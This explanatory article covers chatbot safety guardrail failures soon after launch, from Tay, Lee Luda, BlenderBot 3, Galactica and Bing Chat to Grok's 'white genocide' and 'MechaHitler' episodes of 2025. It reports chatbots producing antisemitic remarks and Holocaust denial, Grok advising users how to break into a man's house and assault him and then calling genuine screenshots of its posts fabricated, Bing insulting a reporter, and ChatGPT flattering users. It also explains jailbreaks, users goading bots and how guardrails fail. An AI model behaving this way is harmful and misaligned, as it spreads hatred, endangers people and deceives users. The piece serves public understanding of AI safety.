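# Safety guardrail failures in newly released chatbots: harmful instructions and antisemitic output soon after launch

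## What are a chatbot's guardrails, and what counts as a failure soon after launch?

A chatbot is a program that replies to written messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a statistical system that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. That text includes weapons manuals and Nazi propaganda as well as recipes, poetry and case law, and the model can produce similar text of any of these kinds. Developers therefore build guardrails, which are any measures they take to stop a chatbot from producing harmful output, whether trained into the model or placed around it. Some organisations use the word more narrowly. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the British government's documentation for its own chatbot, covers only checks on the user's text and on the chatbot's answer.

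Guardrails often fail within hours or days of a release. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler in posts in July 2025, four days after Musk announced an improved version. The two recurrent results of such failures are antisemitic text and dangerous instructions. The US government's audit office, the GAO, classes advice on building weapons, committing crimes and self-harm as harmful content.

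### One request, layer by layer

A chatbot is built on a base model, which has been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to behave as an assistant. A base model only continues text. If a user directly asks for instructions for making a toxic gas, it might continue with an answer, a second question or an imitation of an online quarrel. It does not block such requests. A developer can keep some dangerous material out of the training text, but that requires training the model again from the start, which is the slowest and most expensive change to make.

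Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is part of a longer training process. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that process at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then has the model write its own responses, scores them, and adjusts the model towards the kind that scored well. If responses that decline a harmful request score well, refusal becomes likely, but it isn't guaranteed because the harmful knowledge stays in the model. Developers also can't revise the result quickly. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. Going back to an older model is faster, and took OpenAI about 24 hours in April 2025.

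The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which the software places before the user's message in every conversation. It might forbid advice on weapons, or set a tone. A developer can rewrite it in minutes without changing the model. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns the fact-checking site PolitiFact, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". In that same April episode, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday night and started the rollback on Monday. In February 2025, X users noticed a line in Grok's published prompt instructing it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin wrote that the company reverted the line "immediately" once people pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025). Bad instructions are just as easy to add.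 By Babuschkin's account, one employee had put the line in, thinking it would help.

Classifiers are smaller automated systems around the model that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. One can stop the question about the gas before the model answers, and another can stop the answer before it reaches the screen, so they may still catch the exchange when refusal training has failed. Classifiers sometimes miss harmful content and sometimes block harmless requests, an error called a false positive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company, which makes the chatbot Claude, sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A classifier takes longer to fix than a prompt but less time than a model. Anthropic trained and tested an improved one in under three weeks in June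 2026.

Many chatbots fetch text from the web or social media while composing an answer, and the model receives this text along with the user's question. A fetched page may contain the instructions the user wants, or an opinion that the model then repeats. In July 2025, users asked Grok 4, then xAI's newest model, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", according to xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) recorded. xAI's patch (a change made after release to stop a particular failure) added lines to the prompts, including an instruction to distrust outside sources on questions about the chatbot's identity. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious page can influence an answer even when the chatbot shows users its citations.

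Monitoring starts once people are using the chatbot. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual exchanges and then searches the summaries for abuse that no single exchange would reveal. The company can warn the user or close the account. Monitoring doesn't prevent the first harmful answer, but it may prevent later ones, and it gives the developer evidence about which other guardrails to repair.

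Developers combine these layers because each one fails in some cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence in depth. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* shows the usual illustration, slices of Swiss cheese in which each slice covers the holes in the others. Combining layers is reassuring only if they fail in different cases, and the finding in the title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) suggests that they often fail in the same ones.

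### Two faults behind the same answer

In a hypothetical example, two chatbots are released on the same morning. A user asks each who caused the 2008 financial crisis, and both reply with the same paragraph blaming Jewish bankers.

The first chatbot has searched the web and copied a paragraph from a conspiracy theorist's page. Its developer has a classifier for hateful text but applies it only to what users type, so the copied paragraph isn't checked. With search switched off, the model gives an ordinary account of mortgage lending. This is a guardrail gap, which means that a safeguard is missing, switched off or too narrow, so harmful output the model can produce reaches users.

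The second chatbot has fetched nothing. Its developer rewarded provocative answers during training, and the model has acquired a general leaning towards blaming Jews, which also surfaces in its answers about medicine and football. This is an alignment failure, a fault in the model's learned dispositions, so that it tends towards harmful behaviour even when nobody asks for it. (One variety has a name of its own. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a developer trains a model on a narrow set of examples.)

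The two replies would look identical in screenshots, but the chatbots need different repairs. Extending the classifier to answers would close the gap in the first chatbot. In the second, it would hide the worst sentences without changing the chatbot's leaning.

A developer's own staff can be unsure whether a fault comes from the system message or from training. The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, at first blamed the system message, in a post that Willison (2025) preserved. A few days later, OpenAI said that several changes in training, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, had together weakened the signal that limited flattery. Both explanations may be true, since the system message in use that week told the model to adapt to the user's tone. Steven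 Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it", which is close to a definition of alignment failure.

Outsiders have less evidence for telling these faults apart. Experts who discussed Grok with The American Prospect (2025) that July thought Musk was almost certainly changing the model's training, its system prompt or both, but they couldn't determine which. Distinguishing the faults requires controlled tests, such as repeating a question with one layer removed.

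### Asked for, tricked out or volunteered

The user asked about the gas directly, without disguising the request. A chatbot that complies with such a request has failed the easiest kind of guardrail test.

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets past a model's guardrails. Developers look for jailbreaks before release by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but they do not expect to find them all. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully immune, so the existence of a jailbreak is weak evidence of negligence. How much harm it enables matters more. The usual measure is uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from a model, compared with what they could find elsewhere. "Capability gain", the first item on a severity scale that Anthropic has proposed, is nearly the same idea. The scale also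 considers how many harmful tasks the technique enables, how much work it takes to turn the result into an attack, and how easily other people could obtain the method.

People disagree about where a plain request ends and a jailbreak begins. In November and December 2025, the broadcaster CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as users who were planning school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. The chatbots gave practical help about 75 percent of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. OpenAI objected that the method amounted to adversarial tactics for bypassing safeguards, the news site SOFX reported. The objection has some merit, because a role-played conversation differs from a bare question. But real attackers also have a plan and ask a series of questions,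 so a guardrail that works only on bare questions is too narrow.

Chatbots can also produce harmful output that nobody asked for. In May 2025 Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball, animals and taxes. Czopek noted that xAI attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. If that is right, the fault lay in an instruction that anyone with access could delete. Harmful behaviour without a request is part of the definition of an alignment failure, so unrequested output is a reason to suspect the model's dispositions, but confirming such a failure requires examining the prompt and the material the chatbot fetched.

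### What counts as a launch

A launch can be a new model, a major update or a new function. Updates and new functions count because they can change how a chatbot behaves for millions of people overnight, and earlier tests were run on a system those people no longer use.

OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, but later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". An update can also cause a failure without changing the model itself. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI traced Grok's July posts to an update in the code around the model. According to xAI, the update was live for 16 hours before the company switched the chatbot off, which was a takedown, the temporary or permanent withdrawal of a model or one of its functions.

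New functions bring risks that the old guardrails were not designed for. Before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, so it added new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspect accounts. Google red-teamed AI Overviews, its machine-written summaries at the top of search results, and tried them on a share of real traffic before giving them to all its American users in May 2024. But within weeks of the release, users were sharing a summary that recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza.

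### How failures come to light

Nearly every case of this kind becomes public as a screenshot. A user posts an image of a reply, others try the same question, a journalist repeats it, and the developer may respond. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison had heard of staff at AI developers using the term "screenshot attacks" for bugs whose main danger is an embarrassing picture.

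Screenshots are good evidence that a failure can happen but poor evidence of how often, because people mostly share the shocking replies. An answer that a model gives once in 10,000 attempts will turn up about a hundred times if a million people ask. Google wrote in *AI Overviews*, its account of the 2024 episode, that practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer spread. It reported content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. This figure gives a rate, which screenshots can't, but it is Google's own and leaves out answers that were wrong without breaking a policy.

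Google complained of a large number of faked screenshots, including some that appeared to show dangerous advice about depression and smoking during pregnancy, and advised anyone who saw one to run the search themselves. This check is useful only until the developer patches the system, because a real failure is then as hard to reproduce as a fake one.

Deleted posts are hard to authenticate. Much of what Grok posted on 8 July 2025 survives only in screenshots. A few days earlier, Grok had answered a question about Musk in the first person, as if it were Musk. The post disappeared after almost a day, and Grok then generated replies calling screenshots of it fabricated. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) could contradict those replies only because its reporter had a screen recording. The month before, Grok had assessed a screenshot of a supposed post by Musk as probably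 genuine, and Musk replied that it was fake, as Atlanta Black Star (2025) reported. A chatbot's assessment therefore cannot authenticate an image, even one of its own output.

A chatbot's answers to the same question also vary. For *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader*, journalists at TheWrap asked Grok one Sunday in February 2025 who spread the most disinformation on X, and it named Musk. The next day, it answered the same question with six paragraphs of qualifications. xAI may have changed something in between, but a chatbot's answers differ even when nobody changes the software, because it picks each word partly at random.

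Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how randomness in a model's replies affects refusals. He put 876 harmful requests, none of them worded as jailbreaks, to four small models that anyone can download, running each request 20 times under different randomness settings. Another model then labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests received more than one label. Those figures probably overstate the problem for dangerous instructions, because replies to requests for copyrighted text varied far more than those in any other category, replies about self-harm hardly varied, and some of the changes came from the labelling. Large commercial chatbots may also be more consistent than models of this size. Even so, one failed attempt to reproduce a screenshot does little to discredit it, and reproducing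 it once does not show that the behaviour is common.

Developers' own accounts fill some of these gaps. Only the developer has the logs, the earlier versions and the means to rerun the system with one instruction removed, which is how xAI said it had identified the lines behind the July posts. But the developer also has the most to lose from an unflattering explanation, and outsiders can rarely check its account. Published system prompts help a little. After the surname episode, Willison could link to the exact edits xAI had made. There is no comparable public record of what a company changes in training.

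## Which chatbots failed this way before 2025?

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter (now X) on 23 March 2016. It imitated a young American and was meant to amuse people aged 18 to 24. The plan seemed reasonable because Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce, already had about 40 million users. But within hours Tay was repeating users' racist remarks, and it later produced some of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. When asked about the Holocaust, it replied "It was made up", as Daum News' *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* recounted years later. Microsoft took Tay down 16 hours after the release, according to Gizmodo's *Bing’s AI Prompted a User to Say ‘Heil Hitler’*. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

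Two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Microsoft had built filters, studied how diverse groups of users interacted with Tay, and stress-tested it. Lee blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability, but conceded that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight" in not preparing for it.

Lee did not say what the vulnerability was, but two weaknesses fit the reports. The first is that users could get Tay to repeat their words, which explains the copied slurs and requires no learning. The second is that Microsoft had designed Tay to pick up its way of speaking from the people it talked to, and Mediaite's *Microsoft Apologizes for Its Racist, Hitler-Loving Bot, Says ‘Tay’ Was ‘Attacked’* describes users tutoring it in bigotry. This better explains the posts in Tay's own words, and if Tay did learn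 from those users, deleting tweets would not have repaired the system. "Attack" is a fair word for what the users did, though Microsoft had invited strangers on a public network to shape the chatbot's speech.

Microsoft took Tay off Twitter "for the foreseeable future", according to BBC's *Tay*. Lee promised to bring the chatbot back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

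### Lee Luda's second-hand sentences

The Seoul startup Scatter Lab released Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It attracted 750,000 users in 20 days. By 10 January, users were sharing screenshots in which it claimed to "hate" Black people and called lesbians "creepy", as reported in PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started ‘really hating’ lesbians* (2021).

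South Korea's privacy regulator later worked out how Luda produced its replies, and Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the findings. Scatter Lab trained the system on about 9.4 billion private messages collected from 600,000 users of its other apps. It also filled a database with 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, and Luda answered by selecting one of them. By this account, each hateful reply was a sentence that a real person had once sent, though perhaps about something else. For example, "I can't stand them" might refer to mushrooms in the original chat but become abuse when Luda uses it to answer a question about a minority. A filter that checked each stored sentence on its own would miss this.

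Koreans argued over whether to blame Scatter Lab or the users who had misused Luda, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Lee Jae-woong, a former chief executive of the car-sharing company Socar, said that Scatter Lab should have taken precautions against hate speech before the release. His argument was stronger, because users could influence which sentence Luda produced but had not put the sentences in the system.

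Scatter Lab apologised on 11 January, suspended the service and promised to bring Luda back after improving it. Four days later, it decided to discard the database and the conversation model once the official investigations ended, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. Privacy seems to have influenced that decision more than hate speech did. The regulator's April 2021 fine of 103.3 million won (about $93,000) was also for misusing personal data. A court ruled on a users' lawsuit over the same data in June 2025, and the case then went to appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

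### BlenderBot 3 and the meaning of 0.11 percent

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on Friday, 5 August 2022. By Monday it had shown "signs of anti-Semitic sentiments", Fortune (2022) reported, adding that the chatbot learned from its conversations. Unlike Tay, however, it could not have learned antisemitism from users over the weekend, because the model "is not updated online", as Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in a footnote to *BlenderBot 3*. Meta planned to collect conversations and retrain the model later, in large batches.

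The developers cited Tay as an example of what hostile users can do, and they tested ways of discounting trolls' contributions before retraining. In a test where half of the users were trolls, the model's error rate was 31 percent with ordinary training and 12 percent with the best method.

The antisemitic remarks must therefore have had another source. BlenderBot 3's training text included Reddit discussions, and the system could also search the web and base a reply on a passage copied from a page. Either could supply antisemitic material, and Meta did not trace particular replies in its statement of 8 August. Each reply also had to pass a classifier and a list of forbidden keywords. If a user's message or the chatbot's draft looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject. Shuster and colleagues had chosen this separate classifier over the safety training built into the previous BlenderBot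 because their evaluations suggested the classifier was safer.

Meta kept the chatbot online. In a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Joelle Pineau, who ran the company's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies "painful". She reported that a quarter of participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 of the chatbot's messages, and that 0.11 percent of its responses had been flagged as inappropriate. That is just under 300 responses if the percentage refers to those 260,000 messages.

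The number is low partly because it counts user complaints. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) later paid raters to judge a sample of messages from the first fifteen weeks, with three raters per message. The raters found 1.1 percent of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, about eleven times the share that users had flagged in the same period. At that rate, about 30,000 of its 2.8 million messages would have been inappropriate.

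The gap between raters' judgments and users' flags was widest when people were trying to provoke the chatbot. Xu and colleagues classed roughly 30 percent of users as adversarial or toxic. Raters judged 2.4 percent of the chatbot's messages inappropriate in those users' conversations, against 0.59 percent in ordinary ones. Yet users flagged almost the same share in both, about 0.1 percent. People who goad a chatbot into a slur have little reason to report it. Users also flagged acceptable messages, and raters considered 46 percent of the messages flagged as inappropriate to be good. None of these figures measures antisemitism separately.

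Meta used the conversations and feedback to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, which it announced in June 2023. Raters judged 94.4 percent of its responses good, up from 85.3 percent, and its responses in difficult conversations were also safer.

### Galactica

Meta's second failure of 2022 was Galactica, a model for scientists. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, and its public demo, which went online on 15 November, wrote encyclopedia entries and research papers on request. Tristan Greene, a reporter for The Next Web, soon got it to write papers on the benefits of antisemitism, suicide and eating crushed glass. He also got instructions for making an incendiary weapon, though he said they were incorrect.

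Galactica was close to a base model, though its developers had mixed example tasks into the original training. *Galactica* (2022), the accompanying paper, lists among its limitations the lack of a comparison with separate instruction training. Given the title of a paper praising antisemitism, such a model writes the paper. The demo apparently had some kind of filter, because Greene complained that it could not handle the term AIDS, although it would describe white people as "the only race that has a history of civilization".

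Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told Greene to read the paper's section on toxicity and bias, where the developers found that Galactica produced less toxic text than other models on a standard benchmark. But that benchmark measures how readily a model produces abusive text without being asked to, and Greene had asked for it.

On 17 November the team posted that it had "paused the demo for now", as quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Most critics objected to the fluent scientific nonsense, and antisemitism was not the main reason for the pause. Pineau told VentureBeat a year later that Meta had wanted to make sure people "were not misled into using it". The takedown was partial because anyone could still use the model's code, according to *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022). In February 2023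 Meta made researchers apply for access to its next model, Llama, but someone leaked it about a week later.

### Bing Chat and the five-turn limit

Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said in February 2023 that the company had needed to solve "all of these problems" to avoid mistakes like those it made with Tay. That month Microsoft released Bing Chat, which combined its search engine with a model from OpenAI, to people on a waiting list. The company had red-teamed both the model and the finished product.

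Just over a week later, on 15 February, a user posted a screenshot of an exchange with Bing. The user had been feeding it antisemitic prompts and told it to respect the name Adolf. Bing agreed to use the name but said it hoped the user was not glorifying anyone who had done terrible things. Below that answer, it suggested replies that the user could click to send, including "Yes I am. Heil Hitler!" Microsoft told Gizmodo that it had taken "immediate action" but did not say what it had changed.

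Microsoft's safeguards may not have covered the suggested-reply buttons. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's description of those safeguards from that April, lists search queries, users' prompts and generated responses among the text that classifiers check, but not the suggested replies, which it calls "pre-written". It is hard to believe that anyone at Microsoft wrote this one in advance. The evidence is thin, but checks that covered only the answer would explain why a cautious answer appeared above an appalling button.

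Bing was openly hostile to other users. GBH (2023) reported that it told Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, that he was ugly and unathletic, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Microsoft already had a warning. During tests in India the year before, the chatbot had called a user "irrelevant and doomed", according to a post on a Microsoft forum quoted in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023).

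In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft blamed long conversations. It wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Both problems arise because the model reads the recent conversation, along with the system prompt and search results, before every reply. As an argument grows, it takes up more of that text, while the developer's instructions stay the same length. A hostile reply also becomes part of the text, which makes another hostile reply more likely.

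Microsoft responded around 18 February by limiting conversations to five turns (a turn being one question and one answer) and users to 50 turns a day. A second post, *The new Bing & Edge*, explained that Bing would then prompt users to start a new topic, that they could clear the old conversation by clicking a broom icon, and that only about 1 percent of chats had 50 or more messages. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns, and in March to ten, with 120 a day, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*. The limit probably reduced the long quarrels, but it could not prevent an offensive button from appearing in the second turn.

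### From teaching a chatbot to provoking it

Tay's users could affect what it told other people, while Bing's users could affect only their own conversations, and only until those were cleared. By the time Bing's chatbot was released, developers had largely stopped letting chatbots learn directly from strangers, which Microsoft had blamed for Tay's failure in 2016. But a model that is fixed at release already has its faults, so users discover them rather than create them. Blaming an attack is therefore a weaker excuse for developers, even when the users are as hostile as many of BlenderBot's were.

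Web search can change a chatbot's answers even when the model stays the same, because the web changes. Bing's argument with O'Brien began with complaints about past news coverage of its errors. When a user asked Bing about Gizmodo's article on the salute, Bing denied everything and called Gizmodo "biased and irresponsible".

| Case | Time to discovery | Output | Response | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
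| Tay, 2016 | Hours | Racist posts, Holocaust denial | Takedown after 16 hours, apology | Withdrawn indefinitely |
| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Under three weeks | Racist, homophobic and ableist replies | Suspension, apology | Company decided to discard the model and database |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Within three days | Antisemitic remarks | Kept online, figures published | Retrained successor in 2023 |
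| Galactica, 2022 | Within two days | Papers praising antisemitism and self-harm, weapon instructions | Demo withdrawn on 17 November | Demo stayed down, model remained available |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Just over a week | Nazi salute as a suggested reply, insults | Undisclosed fix, five-turn limit | Limit doubled by March |

Developers still use most of these remedies. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI deleted posts, removed a line from the system prompt and announced a block on hate speech before Grok posts, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. Grok also stopped giving text replies for a time. Developers also still retrain models on users' reactions, which can backfire. Meta collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from BlenderBot's users, and the same kind of signal helped make ChatGPT overly flattering in April 2025. The strict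 limit on conversation length lasted only weeks in its original form. Scatter Lab's remedy, discarding the model, is the most thorough, and none of the other developers here announced anything like it.

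## How did Grok come to praise Hitler in July 2025?

People can talk to Grok privately, as they would to ChatGPT, or type "@grok" in a post on X to get a public reply from a bot. The antisemitic posts of July 2025 came from the public bot, as The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, pointed out. Microsoft's Tay had also answered strangers publicly on the same social network nine years earlier. xAI later blamed users' posts for Grok's behavior, as Microsoft had for Tay's, but it also blamed its own instructions to the bot.

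### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

The public bot had already failed in a different way two months earlier. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed its system prompt to make it give "a specific response on a political topic", according to the xAI statement that Gruber (2025) quotes. The topic was the unsupported claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide. Czopek reports that when one user asked whether details about a baseball pitcher's pay were accurate, the bot replied with a paragraph about farm attacks and a South African court ruling, and did not mention baseball. It also brought up South Africa in response to a video of a cat drinking water, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*.

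xAI said the change violated its policies, but did not say who had made it, an omission that Gruber mocked. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

Independent researchers then produced similar replies by placing a short text before each question, instructing Grok to treat the claims of white genocide as true and to cite the chant "Kill the Boer" (Informed Comment, 2025). This supports xAI's explanation because it shows that a short instruction is enough to produce such replies.

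In the same month, the bot wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of 6 million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI blamed the unauthorized modification for that as well, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which 16 members of Congress signed. That explanation is harder to accept because, by xAI's own description, the modification concerned a single political topic, which was evidently not the Holocaust.

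### From Musk's announcement to the shutdown

In June 2025, Grok wrote that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR notes that this is true, but Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. On 21 June he asked X users for "divisive facts" for training Grok, meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The suggestions included Holocaust denial, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). Outsiders don't know whether xAI trained Grok on any of them.

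On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. He didn't say what had changed.

The first antisemitic exchange to draw wide attention took place the next day. Someone on X had written that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know", and a user asked Grok what there was to know. Grok listed supposed propaganda in Hollywood, including "anti-white stereotypes". When another user asked whether a particular group was responsible, it named "Jewish executives", as Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) reported.

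On Sunday 6 July, new lines appeared in the system prompt that xAI publishes for Grok. They instructed it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated. The same revision apparently removed some lines that advised caution about X posts and search results. *No Grok No*, an essay written on 9 July, quotes Wyatt Walls, an experienced tester of language models, who noticed the removal. The two changes were riskier together than either was alone, because a model that treats X posts with less caution can more easily accept a bigoted post as substantiation for a politically incorrect claim.

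At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI changed some of the code around the public bot. xAI staff noticed bad replies the next morning and disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the change. These times come from xAI's later statement, which the Dutch web page *groks instructies* reproduces at length.

### What the bot posted, and what users had asked

The best-documented exchange of 8 July began when a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok named her as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in that month's Texas floods, and said of her surname, "Every damn time". Antisemites use the phrase in reply to Jewish surnames to imply that Jews are behind whatever has gone wrong.

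The identification was false. An X account under that name had posted a cruel comment about the children, but The Daily Dot described the account as likely fake. NPR found no apparent connection between the woman and the account. It also found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods.

Grok made this insinuation without being asked about the surname. CBS News reported that when several users asked what it meant, Grok replied that people with such surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". A bot with working guardrails would have withdrawn the remark instead of elaborating on it. The members of Congress wrote that Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope, apparently this one, more than 100 times in an hour. Their figure doesn't separate prompted replies from unprompted ones.

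Grok praised Hitler in answer to users' questions. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, had written a post drawing attention to Grok's posts. Under it, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited "to deal with this problem". The question was loaded but did not name anyone. Grok replied, "Adolf Hitler, no question", and when another user asked why he would be effective, it recommended stripping people of their rights and putting them in camps. In other threads, neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

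"MechaHitler" is a character from the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. According to *No Grok No*, a user baited Grok by offering it a choice between that name and another provocative one. Grok enthusiastically adopted "MechaHitler" and later called this "pure satire". The essay describes it as a slight exaggeration to say that Grok proclaimed itself MechaHitler, but adds that no other language model would have fallen for the trick.

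Grok's violent replies were all responses to user requests. Will Stancil, a lawyer and former candidate for local office in Minnesota, often argues about politics on X. According to *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025), users asked Grok how to break into his house and assault him, and it gave them advice. Other users joined in, and Stancil said there were "hundreds and hundreds" of such posts. He considered suing X. As Saeedy describes them, the requests were undisguised.

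The sorting is only approximate. *No Grok No* says that messages to Grok can contain instructions invisible to other users, so a reply that looks unprompted in a screenshot may have been engineered. The essay adds that people were deliberately trying to provoke the worst replies they could. Neither point accounts for the surname remark, which Grok repeated in many threads. Engadget also reported that some of the replies with Nazi references were unprompted.

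### The deletions, a new model and an apology

As criticism grew, Grok began posting explanations for its earlier output. It wrote in one post that "Elon's recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters". In another, at around 6 p.m. Eastern time, it called the earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". Neither post is good evidence of the cause because, as The Forward cautioned, a chatbot may just infer what a correct explanation would sound like.

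By that afternoon, the bot was replying only with images, and then the images stopped too. At about 7 p.m. Eastern, the Grok account posted that xAI was removing the inappropriate posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. According to xAI's timeline, the company had switched the bot off at 6:13 p.m., so a person presumably wrote that statement.

The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called the bot "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". In a brief test, it had found the new version reproducing terms that extremists often use. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X that morning, without saying whether her decision was related to the posts. Late the same day, xAI released Grok 4 as planned. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*,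 the company had not published a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model and its safety tests.

xAI's apology appeared on the Grok account in the night of 11 to 12 July. The company was sorry for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". It also gave a technical explanation far more detailed than anything Microsoft had published about Tay.

### xAI's explanation, step by step

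According to xAI, the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". The public bot consists of a model, a system prompt, tools such as search, and the software that connects them. On the night of 7 July, xAI updated part of that software "upstream" of the bot, presumably the part that assembles the text the model reads.

The update unintentionally appended 11 old instructions, which xAI no longer meant to use, to the model's input. Several were harmless, such as those telling Grok to reply in the language of the post and not to include links.

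xAI reran the system with parts removed and identified three harmful lines in Grok's instructions. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response. The third, which began "Reply to the post just like a human", was an instruction to give an engaging answer.

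xAI's account of the effect is that these lines led the bot to put engagement ahead of its "core values". Because it was also supposed to match the tone of the post, it gave priority to earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. If a user had written something antisemitic, the bot would reinforce it. Its reply then became part of the thread, and the next user could push it further. (Bing Chat's long quarrels in 2023 had escalated in a similar way, but Bing's replies had only one reader.)

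xAI deleted the appended instructions it had blamed and restructured the system. It then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the failure, to confirm that they no longer did. It also added monitoring and new pre-release checks. The company said it already tested each model both alone and connected to the bot, using red-teaming and simulated X users. Either xAI did not run those tests on the 7 July update, or the tests missed a failure that users found within hours.

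### How well the explanation fits

The explanation accounts for why the failure seems to have been limited to Grok's public replies. On 9 July, days before xAI's statement, *No Grok No* noted that the private version of Grok was by all reports behaving normally. xAI later said that none of its other services had been affected. If both versions ran on the same model, a fault in the model alone should have produced similar replies in private conversations.

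The wording of the posts also offers some support. In its "MechaHitler" reply, Grok called itself "engineered for maximum based output", and one of the appended instructions described it as "maximally based". ("Based" is slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who objects.) This is only suggestive, because Musk had been calling Grok "based" since its launch.

The 7 July update that xAI blamed may explain why Grok became so much worse on 8 July, but it cannot explain how the trouble began. The exchange about Jewish executives took place on 5 July, and once the Steinberg posts had attracted attention, users found other strange replies going back to that day. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, a senior fellow at the American Immigration Council, told his followers that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this was not new.

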